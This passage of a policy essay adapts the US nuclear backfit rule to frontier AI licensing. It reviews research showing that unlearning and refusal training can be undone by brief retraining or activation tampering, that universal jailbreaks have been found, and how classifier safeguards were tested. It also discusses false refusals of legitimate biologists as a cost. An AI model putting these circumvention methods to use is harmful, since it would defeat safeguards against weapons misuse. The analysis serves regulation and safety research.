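# Imposing new requirements on existing frontier AI licensees when knowledge of the risk changes

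## What a backfit is, and where frontier AI licensing stands

In US nuclear law, a backfit is a change to an already licensed plant, or to how its owner runs it, that results from a new requirement or a new official interpretation of an existing one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, may demand such changes, but its backfit rule requires it to justify them first. The same problem can arise with any hazardous technology that a regulator licenses while people are still learning how hazardous it is, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

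Suppose a government requires developers of frontier AI models to obtain a licence, and one developer's model can provide enough chemistry and biology knowledge to help somebody make a weapon. The developer has used refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In tests submitted to the regulator, the model refuses nearly every question about weapons, and the regulator grants the licence partly for that reason. A year later, researchers publish a cheap way to remove the refusals. The developer has done nothing identifiably wrong, the model is the one the regulator approved, and other businesses now depend on it. The regulator has to decide whether it can impose new requirements, on what grounds, and whether to consider the expense to the developer.

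### Licence, licensing basis and safety case

A licence is permission that a firm must legally obtain before doing something, usually with conditions attached. A duty to publish or report is weaker, because the firm can start work without approval. In US nuclear law, the terms of a licence can change after it is issued. Under Part 53, the newest set of reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the terms of every licence can be amended when Congress changes the Atomic Energy Act or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues new rules and orders under it. The backfit rule therefore limits a power to change licence terms that the NRC already has.

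The licensing basis is the body of facts, commitments and arguments on which the regulator relied when it granted the licence. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), written by NRC staff, describes the material that already binds a plant at any given moment. This includes explicit legal requirements, such as regulations, orders and the licence with its technical specifications; the owner's written commitments, whether in the plant's final safety analysis report or in letters answering an inspector; and the agency's documented interpretations of its more general regulations. The AI developer's refusal tests would belong to the licensing basis, but it would matter a good deal whether the application presented them as a description of the model or as a commitment about how the model would continue to behave.

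A safety case is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A US reactor's safety analysis report serves much the same purpose. In a safety case, an AI developer might argue that its model has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, that tests show the refusals hold, and that the risk to the public is therefore acceptably low. Once researchers show that the refusals do not hold, that conclusion is unsupported unless the developer also relied on another safeguard, such as a classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones) or limits on who may use the model.

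### What counts as a backfit

Paragraph (a)(1) of 10 CFR 50.109, the *Backfitting* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a backfit by three elements. First, there must be a change to the facility's systems, structures, components or design, to its design approval or manufacturing licence, or to the procedures or organisation needed to design, build or run it. Second, the change must be one that may result from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff position interpreting the regulations that is new or different from the earlier one. Third, the new requirement or position must come after a fixed date, which for an operating plant is generally the date of its operating licence.

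Much of this applies easily to AI. An order to put a classifier on a model's outputs would add to the system. Requiring the developer to monitor its accounts for weapons-related use would change its procedures, and requiring a permanent team to attack its own safeguards would change its organisation. The part about interpretation is the easiest to overlook. A regulation might require only "reasonable safeguards", and the regulator might always have accepted refusal tests as sufficient. If the regulator now reads the phrase to require safeguards that survive deliberate tampering, it has changed its position, even though the wording of the regulation is the same. If the NRC did the equivalent, its licensees could call it a backfit.

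Allison and colleagues exclude from the rule actions that are optional for the licensee, purely administrative matters, most relaxations, and requirements imposed by statute. If a legislature passed a law requiring every licensed developer to run a classifier, a regulator working under a copy of this rule would not have to justify the requirement. Requests for information are also excluded, although the NRC must still show, in a lighter analysis, that the burden of answering is reasonable given the possible safety significance of the issue. This exclusion would be useful to an AI regulator, whose first response to worrying research would presumably be to ask questions.

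Licensees sometimes dispute the NRC's view of what counts as a backfit. *Applicability of Plant-Specific Backfit Requirements to Plants Undergoing Decommissioning* (Travers, 1998) describes a dispute over Maine Yankee, a reactor whose owner had permanently shut it down in 1997 and wanted relief from emergency planning rules. The NRC staff first wanted an analysis of how fast the spent fuel pool would heat up if it lost cooling. The owner and the industry's trade body claimed that this was a backfit without the proper review. The staff rejected both claims, and the owner's appeal was still open almost a year after the original request.

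Optional requests also cause trouble. Allison and colleagues report that in surveys the NRC ran in 1989 and 1990, plant owners complained that the agency treated optional actions as requirements and might think badly of a firm that declined them or filed a backfit claim. A regulator that can get what it wants by asking has less need of a formal ground, and an AI regulator dealing with a handful of large developers could easily come to rely on requests in the same way.

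*Backfitting Guidelines* (Benowitz, Klett and Reed, 2020), a draft revision of the 1990 guide, uses "forward fitting" for a related practice, in which the NRC grants an approval a licensee has requested only if the licensee accepts a new requirement it did not request. Reactor owners request such approvals from time to time, but AI developers replace their models every few months. If each replacement needed approval, a regulator could impose many of its new requirements that way and would seldom have to reopen an old licence. Imposing new requirements on models already in use would still take a backfit.

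### The grounds for imposing one

The default favours the licensee. The NRC must carry out a systematic, documented analysis, and it may impose the backfit only if it finds "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of the common defence and security, and finds that this increase justifies the costs to that facility. The Commission considers factors including the change in risk to the public, the cost of installation and downtime, the burden on the agency's staff, differences in plant type and age, and whether the measure is interim or final.

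The rule exempts some cases from that analysis. These exceptions depend on adequate protection, the level of public safety that US nuclear law requires of every licensee regardless of cost.

| Ground | What the NRC must find | Part that cost plays |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The change is necessary to bring the plant into line with its licence, the Commission's rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments | None in deciding whether to act |
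| Adequate protection | Action is necessary to ensure adequate protection of the public | None in deciding whether to act, and the NRC must act |
| Redefining adequate protection | The action sets or resets the level that counts as adequate | None in deciding whether to act |
| Cost-justified substantial increase | Overall protection rises substantially | The gain must justify the direct and indirect costs |

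A change imposed under one of the exceptions is still a backfit, and the agency has to document its objectives, its reasons and its basis for using the exception. In an emergency, it may act first and write the evaluation afterwards. If there are several ways to comply or to reach adequate protection, the licensee can ordinarily choose among them. If the Commission has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost in choosing one.

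In the AI case, the finding that refusals are easy to remove is not enough to determine which ground the regulator can use. If the developer committed in writing to a model that would withstand known ways of removing refusals, the regulator could rely on compliance and demand a fix without weighing the cost. If there was no such commitment, the regulator would next ask whether the public still has adequate protection. If the refusals were the only safeguard keeping an ordinary user from getting a workable weapon recipe, protection is probably inadequate, and a regulator under this rule would have to act. If a classifier catches most of the same material, protection may be adequate, and a demand for better refusal training would have to pass the cost test.

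The regulator might also conclude from the research that its old standard was too low, and raise it. This would make licensees uncomfortable, since an agency that could redefine adequate protection whenever it liked would rarely have to apply the cost test. The NRC has often used the exceptions. Allison and colleagues note that it issued many of the bulletins, generic letters and guides that counted as backfits after 1985 without a backfit analysis, because it considered them necessary for compliance or adequate protection.

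### How the rule came about

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, adopted the first backfit rule in March 1970. Plant owners complained that it was ineffective. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC imposed many new requirements on reactors already running. In November 1981 the agency set up a committee of senior managers to review proposed requirements that would affect many plants at once, partly to eliminate unnecessary burdens. According to Travers, the complaints about the 1970 rule led the NRC to issue a policy statement on backfitting in 1983 and to start rewriting the rule, and it adopted the new version in 1985.

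The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged that version, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck it down because it left unclear whether the NRC could consider cost where adequate protection was at stake. The NRC issued a revised rule in June 1988, which the court upheld and which remains in force in substance. The revision gives something both to plant owners, who wanted more restraint on the agency, and to critics of the industry, who wanted a minimum level of safety that could not be lowered on grounds of cost.

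The Code of Federal Regulations records amendments to the backfit rule in 1989, 2007 and July 2024, and none between then and 17 July 2026, although President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025. Section 5(f) of Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), instructs the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. The order requires final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026.

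The NRC responded to section 5(f) in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The rule would change Parts 52 and 53 of the agency's regulations for licensees that build from a certified design (one that the NRC has approved in advance for repeated use) or under a manufacturing licence. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the Commission could no longer order a change to certified design information on the grounds that it would increase standardisation.

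The NRC's summary of the major provisions includes no amendment to § 50.109, though the 553-page proposal could still contain a small one. The final version is late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker that the advocacy group last updated on 1 September, gives an expected date of 26 February 2027. A separate package on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, which also affects Part 50, is expected on 31 March 2027.

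Part 53 became final in March 2026, and applicants for new reactors can use it instead of the older frameworks. It has its own backfit rule, § 53.1590 of the Code of Federal Regulations, with the same exceptions and the same cost test in almost the same words. The differences are small. The only starting date left is the date of the plant's licence, and the definition no longer includes manufacturing licences. The Commission kept the structure even though it was writing for reactor types that may look very little like the ones it had in mind in 1988, and under a president who wanted lighter regulation. That is some evidence that the structure does not depend on one reactor technology, though whether it would suit a technology outside the nuclear industry is a much bigger question.

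### Where AI law stands in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers of frontier models to hold a licence. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The idea returned briefly in spring 2026, after Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them.

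Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is much milder. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

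Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This fairly narrow disclaimer stops agencies from reading a licensing power into section 3, but Congress could still create one by statute. In the case of the failed safeguard, federal testers with early access might well be the first to discover that a model's refusals are easy to remove, but section 3 gives them no power to make the developer act. The government does have other tools, and ten days later it used an export control directive to cut non-US citizens off from two of Anthropic's models.

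Three states have gone further than the federal government, but none requires a license. California enacted S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025; New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December; and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. CSIS found that all three laws require developers to write, update and publish a safety framework (often with redactions), assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic outcomes. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used them.

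None of this is a licence in the sense used here, because the developer writes its own framework and may release its model without official approval. So there is no licensing basis in the strict sense, since no regulator relied on any commitments in approving the release. A published framework somewhat resembles a reactor owner's written commitments, and a state has a fairly strong position against a company that promised a safeguard and then dropped it. The case that opened this section is harder, because the company does everything it promised and the safeguard turns out not to work. The state can then point to the duty to keep the framework current, but the company decides what the new framework will contain.

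California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, S.B. 1047, which included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills that CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York revives that duty. John Bailey defends the lighter approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems a fair argument against writing detailed technical rules in advance, but it is a weaker argument against a power to respond when the facts change, which is what a backfit rule governs. The state laws may not last in their present form, since a bipartisan discussion draft in the House would suspend state regulation of model development for three years.

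Other governments have also mostly imposed duties on developers instead of requiring licences. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, and officials can apply its stricter duties to a smaller model by designating it as a systemic risk. However, the Act does not require developers to have a licence to train or release a model.

China comes closest to a registration system. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company builds but does not release. Officials hold a file on what the provider of each registered service told them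 about safety, which is probably the nearest thing in current AI law to a licensing basis.

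## Judging evidence that unlearning or refusal training has failed

Before a regulator can impose a backfit on any ground, such as a broken commitment or inadequate protection of the public, it has to decide what the new research shows about the developer's model. Researchers often publish attacks on AI safeguards, but they run most of them on small models that anyone can download. Their results can be correct and still have little bearing on the licensed product. A regulator can also err by trusting a safeguard that passed a weak test, since it may fail the first serious attempt to break it.

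### How refusal training and unlearning work

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, and it absorbs much of what the text contains, including material on pathogens and software vulnerabilities. This sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

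In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests, often with a refusal marked as the better response and a real answer marked as the worse one, until refusals become much more likely. This is meant only to change the model's behaviour, and the knowledge behind the answer stays in the weights.

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training. The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of material the model should keep, such as general biology, and trains the model to do badly on the first while staying good at the second. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, separates methods that change the model's weights from methods that leave them alone and intervene while the model is running. Changing the weights can damage the model's general ability. Run-time methods avoid that, but they may only stop the model from giving the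 answer.

It matters what an applicant means by "unlearned". *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition. Consider a question that can only be answered by knowing the fact, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would have been the same whichever year was true. Formally, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *θ* is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning process, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that the altered weights reveal about the answer. Otherwise, some of the knowledge remains in the model and someone may recover it.

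Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. A licensing authority could sensibly ask applicants to do the same, because the answer determines which later findings would contradict the licensing basis.

### Tests of unlearning

Most of these tests use the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which subject experts wrote. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each is multiple-choice with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

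*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion weights. The original model answered 64.4% of test questions on hazardous topics correctly. Its score fell to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. The researchers then briefly retrained the unlearned model on a handful of examples, and its score rose to 62.4%.

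Łucki and colleagues also tested whether the retraining itself had taught the model the answers. They retrained it on ten examples that had no overlap with the hazardous questions, and it still reached 61.6%. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach that much virology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

The same experiment also tested refusal training on the same topics, and that model scored 27.9% at first and 57.3% after the brief retraining. A second unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), started at 29.5% and went back up only to 47.4%. Retraining restored about 94% of the performance lost to RMU, about 80% of that lost to refusal training and about half of that lost to NPO. Training on a thousand unrelated examples undid all three. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing unlearning methods are not meaningfully sturdier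 than safety fine-tuning. That seems right for RMU but slightly harsh on NPO.

Deeb and Roger ran a cleaner test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. They took sets of facts that have nothing to do with one another, such as the years in which historical events happened, and made Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and questioned it on the remaining fifth. Knowing one date is no help in guessing another, so any that came back must have survived the unlearning. Their measure is:

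recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. A high rate is strong evidence that the knowledge survived. A low rate would not prove that the knowledge was gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also works only for separate facts, so it could not check whether a model had lost a skill, such as planning an experiment.

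Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, producing 65 variants, and tried eleven attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives the biology scores for four of the methods, with a separate score for how well the model still holds a conversation.

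| Version of Llama 3 8B | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A regulator would probably see a single figure, which could easily be the wrong one. Che and colleagues calculate an unlearning score by subtracting the drop in general ability from the drop in the biology score, then dividing by the largest possible drop, from the original score to random guessing. For representation rerouting, the biology score fell by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, so the unlearning score is 0.43 ÷ 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1. A developer could truthfully put 0.96 in a licence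 application. But the formula leaves out tampering, and 16 or fewer steps of retraining restored over 30 percentage points of the biology score for every method that kept the model useful. The tamper attack resistance method held up, but its model could barely produce fluent text.

Newer methods do somewhat better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on biology questions, where random guessing would get 25% right. After unlearning with NPO, the model got about 26% right. This rose to 51% after three rounds of relearning, and to 63% when the researchers used 60 examples. With the paper's new method added to NPO, the model got about 36% right after relearning on the same 60 examples. The paper reports one minus these scores, so 36% appears there as 0.64.

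That is real progress, but only against a light attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. They retrained the models on the benchmark's own material, excluding the test questions, so some of the apparent recovery may have been new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a more robust method, warns that practitioners may wrongly treat unlearning as a complete safety guarantee.

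### Filtering the training data instead

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious keywords and, in one version, passed them to a small classifier. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training and left the models' general abilities intact.

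The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the material that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards could withstand. Retraining on ordinary text, which quickly undid the effects of the unlearning methods in the same study, made no difference to the filtered models.

When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as any other model. Adding an unlearning method helped prevent this, but no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage may need little help from the model. That seems reasonable for simple facts, but less so for planning and troubleshooting.

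Timing is the bigger difficulty for a backfit, because a developer cannot filter the training data of a model that already exists. A regulator that wanted data filtering as a safeguard on a licensed model would in effect be asking the developer to train a new one.

### Tests of refusal training

The weakness of refusal training has been publicly known since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could stop OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from refusing harmful requests. GPT-3.5 ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so the result did not depend on anyone having the weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, examined how refusal works inside open chat models. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but when the researchers suppressed one feature of the models' internal activity, they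 refused less often and gave unsafe answers.

A reply, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that each had its own internal pattern, and that several components remained after the researchers removed one. This correction matters for the science but gives regulators little reassurance, because the finding that people can cheaply strip refusals out of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) still holds.

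The best evidence on hosted commercial systems comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests them by arrangement with the companies. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works across most harmful requests of a given kind.

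The effort involved varies widely. In two tests of biological misuse on leading models released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards and quicker repair of known weaknesses, and expects that a novice would take far longer. It also found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack, so a regulator should not assume that a licensee's newer model is the safer one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the institute's Xander Davies put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

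### Classifiers as the replacement

When refusals fail, the obvious requirement is a classifier. Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most developers, although its own staff wrote the papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the answer as the model produced it.

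"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a test in which 405 people were invited to break a prototype protected by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it, using attacks that were not in its training. It refused over 95% of them, against 14% for the model without classifiers. It used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The version that withstood the human testers was therefore not the practical one, which a regulator reading only the abstract might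 miss.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, retested the older design, found two classes of attack that got past it, and then built three successors. The table compares the four systems. A "serious vulnerability" here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
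|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screening, then a closer check | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system added roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

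In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% false refusal rate as an 87% improvement, a comparison with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured. Compared with the older design's 0.073% in the table, the improvement is about a third. The two comparisons presumably rest on different versions and different traffic, so a regulator should ask which one a licensee is using. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, 0.05% is still 5,000 refusals, most of them probably to people with ordinary reasons for asking.

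Those people are also concentrated in a few professions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A rate averaged over all traffic would barely change even if the model became useless to working biologists. The burden of a replacement safeguard belongs in the cost test, but the regulator should collect these numbers while gathering evidence.

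Classifiers do not permanently solve the problem either. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the second-to-last system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

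### How the evidence can mislead

Some results exaggerate the failure. The main unlearning experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, much smaller than those a licensing scheme would cover, and Che and colleagues caution that models outside the one family they studied may behave differently. A large model might store hazardous knowledge more redundantly, making it harder to remove, or its developer might have better methods. The small-model results alone are not enough to tell which.

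Scores on WMDP also measure factual recall, which is only part of what a weapon-maker would need. A successful jailbreak may help an attacker less than it appears to, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues used two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

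Other test results make failed unlearning look successful. These are more dangerous for a regulator, because the reassuring test is usually the one in the licence application. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks may significantly overestimate how well unlearning has worked, because they use only direct questions. For example, earlier researchers had reported that a well-known automated prompt attack did not work against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues made modest changes to the attack and raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the model.

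Deeb and Roger found that two of their unlearning methods did well on invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly beforehand, but failed on facts from pretraining. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35%. Hazardous knowledge nearly always comes from pretraining, so a developer that demonstrated unlearning on freshly taught facts would be testing an easier case.

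Poorly chosen questions can make a test misleading, because a model that appears to know something about weapons may only have learned patterns common in multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

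A company that has fixed a known weakness will naturally want to report success against that weakness. After the June 2026 dispute over a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is good evidence that the classifier blocks the reported technique, but very little evidence that it would block a new one.

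### Four questions for the regulator

With that in mind, a regulator with a worrying paper on its desk can ask four things.

1. **Does the result hold on the licensee's own model?**
2. **Does the failure need access that users lack, such as the weights or a fine-tuning service?**
3. **Do other safeguards still stand?**
4. **How much extra help would an attacker gain?**

The questions are in this order because the early ones are quicker to answer and can end the inquiry. Repeating a published attack on a particular model usually takes hours or days, while measuring how much a model would help a would-be poisoner requires a controlled study with human volunteers.

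The question about access needs the most care, because an attack that requires the weights can be informative even when the licensee keeps its weights private. Che and colleagues found that on 64 of their 65 models, the stronger of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack. When the UK institute tried private prompt attacks, retraining was still at least as strong on 60 of the 65. Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might one day achieve. If heavy tampering recovers nothing, prompts probably won't either. Successful tampering shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but the regulator then has to find out whether an ordinary user could get at it.

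### An unlearning case

Suppose a licensee has released an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. Its application relied on unlearning and reported a biology score of 26%, about the same as guessing. A new paper shows that a few steps of retraining undid the same method's effects in another company's 8-billion-weight model.

The paper is a good reason to investigate the licensee's model, but it does not settle anything about a model nine times the size. The regulator can ask for Deeb and Roger's held-back-facts test on that model, together with a range of tampering attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) provides standard attacks and standard measures of both harmfulness and usefulness. If the score returns to 65% after 16 steps of retraining, the licensee may object that the retraining taught the model the answers. But the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which had never learned the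 material, did not pick it up in 10,000 steps, so a model that recovers in 16 almost certainly still had the knowledge.

Everyone has the weights, so access is no real barrier. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a single step of retraining raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

An open-weight model has effectively no other safeguards. A user who has downloaded it can strip out its refusals and decline to run a classifier. The AI Security Institute adds that nobody can patch the weaknesses of an open-weight model after release. Only filtering the training data would have survived the download, and the licensee would have had to do that before training.

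The licensee's best argument is that the restored model gives an attacker little extra help. A mediocre model may offer no more than a library and a search engine would, so the comparison should be with what people can do without the model. The AI Security Institute made a comparison of this kind with frontier models. It found that non-experts who used them to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

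Odds are easily misread as probabilities. If one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about one in three succeeded with the model. The institute's confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, which on the same assumption gives 24% to 47%. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could produce the virus, although the institute reports that in its internal studies novices with a model's help have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

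These figures suggest that the failure matters a good deal if the licensee's model was near the frontier at release. If the model was far behind, the regulator would need a study of that particular model before drawing that conclusion.

The answers change if the same licensee keeps the same model on its own servers. The relevant results from Che and colleagues are then those for prompt attacks. The best prompt attack against each of the eight unlearning methods raised the biology score by between 1 and 14 percentage points. Łucki and colleagues found a stronger prompt that raised it by 24 points, but they used the model's weights to design it. The licensee could also still be running a classifier. The knowledge would still be in the weights, so the regulator would have reason to worry about theft or any fine-tuning service the company sells, but much less reason to think that ordinary users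 had gained anything.

### A refusal case

The developer from the opening example runs a hosted model with refusal training, and researchers have published a cheap way to remove the refusals.

The regulator should expect that the safeguards on the licensee's own model can be broken, because the AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. It should still test the model rather than rely on inference, since a skilled tester needs only between ten minutes and a few days. The time taken is also useful evidence of how hard the attack is.

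The access someone needs depends on the published method. A method that alters the model's internal activity, as in the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, does not work for someone who can only type into a chat window. If the developer offers fine-tuning to its customers, the regulator should test that service too, because the GPT-3.5 result from 2023 showed that such a service can be enough to undo refusal training. If the method is a prompt, anyone with an account can use it.

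The regulator should ask for tests of how well the classifier protects a version of the model that always complies, to learn how the rest of the system performs without refusals. Refusal training may have added little protection. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the model alone refused 14% of the attacks and the model with classifiers refused over 95%, and Cunningham and colleagues treat the classifiers as the main determinant of the whole system's robustness. A developer that relied on refusals alone has therefore lost nearly all its protection, while one with a good classifier has lost fairly little, even if the published findings about their models are identical.

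To judge how much extra help the model gives an attacker, the tester should grade its answers for accuracy and detail as well as count how often it complies. The AI Security Institute warns that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. The developer may argue that fixing its own model would achieve nothing because an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

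That argument is sometimes true, and the regulator should accept it where an equally capable unguarded model is already public. It is a poor argument for a developer at the frontier. TamperBench puts the gap between the best closed and open models at only several months, so the licensee's safeguard will not keep the capability out of circulation for long, but the delay is still useful. The AI Security Institute calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and laboratories can prepare. A regulator could reasonably decide that this period is worth protecting, and a safeguard that anyone can remove in ten minutes does not protect it.

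## Finding which licensees relied on the safeguard and whether they are in breach

Once the regulator accepts that an unlearning method has failed, it needs to know which licences depended on it. Researchers will usually have tested the method on one or two models. Other developers may use it under a different name, or may have told the regulator only that they "removed hazardous knowledge". Some will have mentioned unlearning in their applications while relying mainly on something else. The regulator can start with its own files, but these describe each model as it was when the developer applied, and most developers will have updated their models since.

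### Asking before ordering

Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), a standing condition of US reactor licences, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can at any time before a licence expires require the licensee to submit written statements that help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Someone at the company must sign the statements under oath or affirmation. The NRC says the oath is mainly meant to make the signer more aware of the legal duty to tell the truth.

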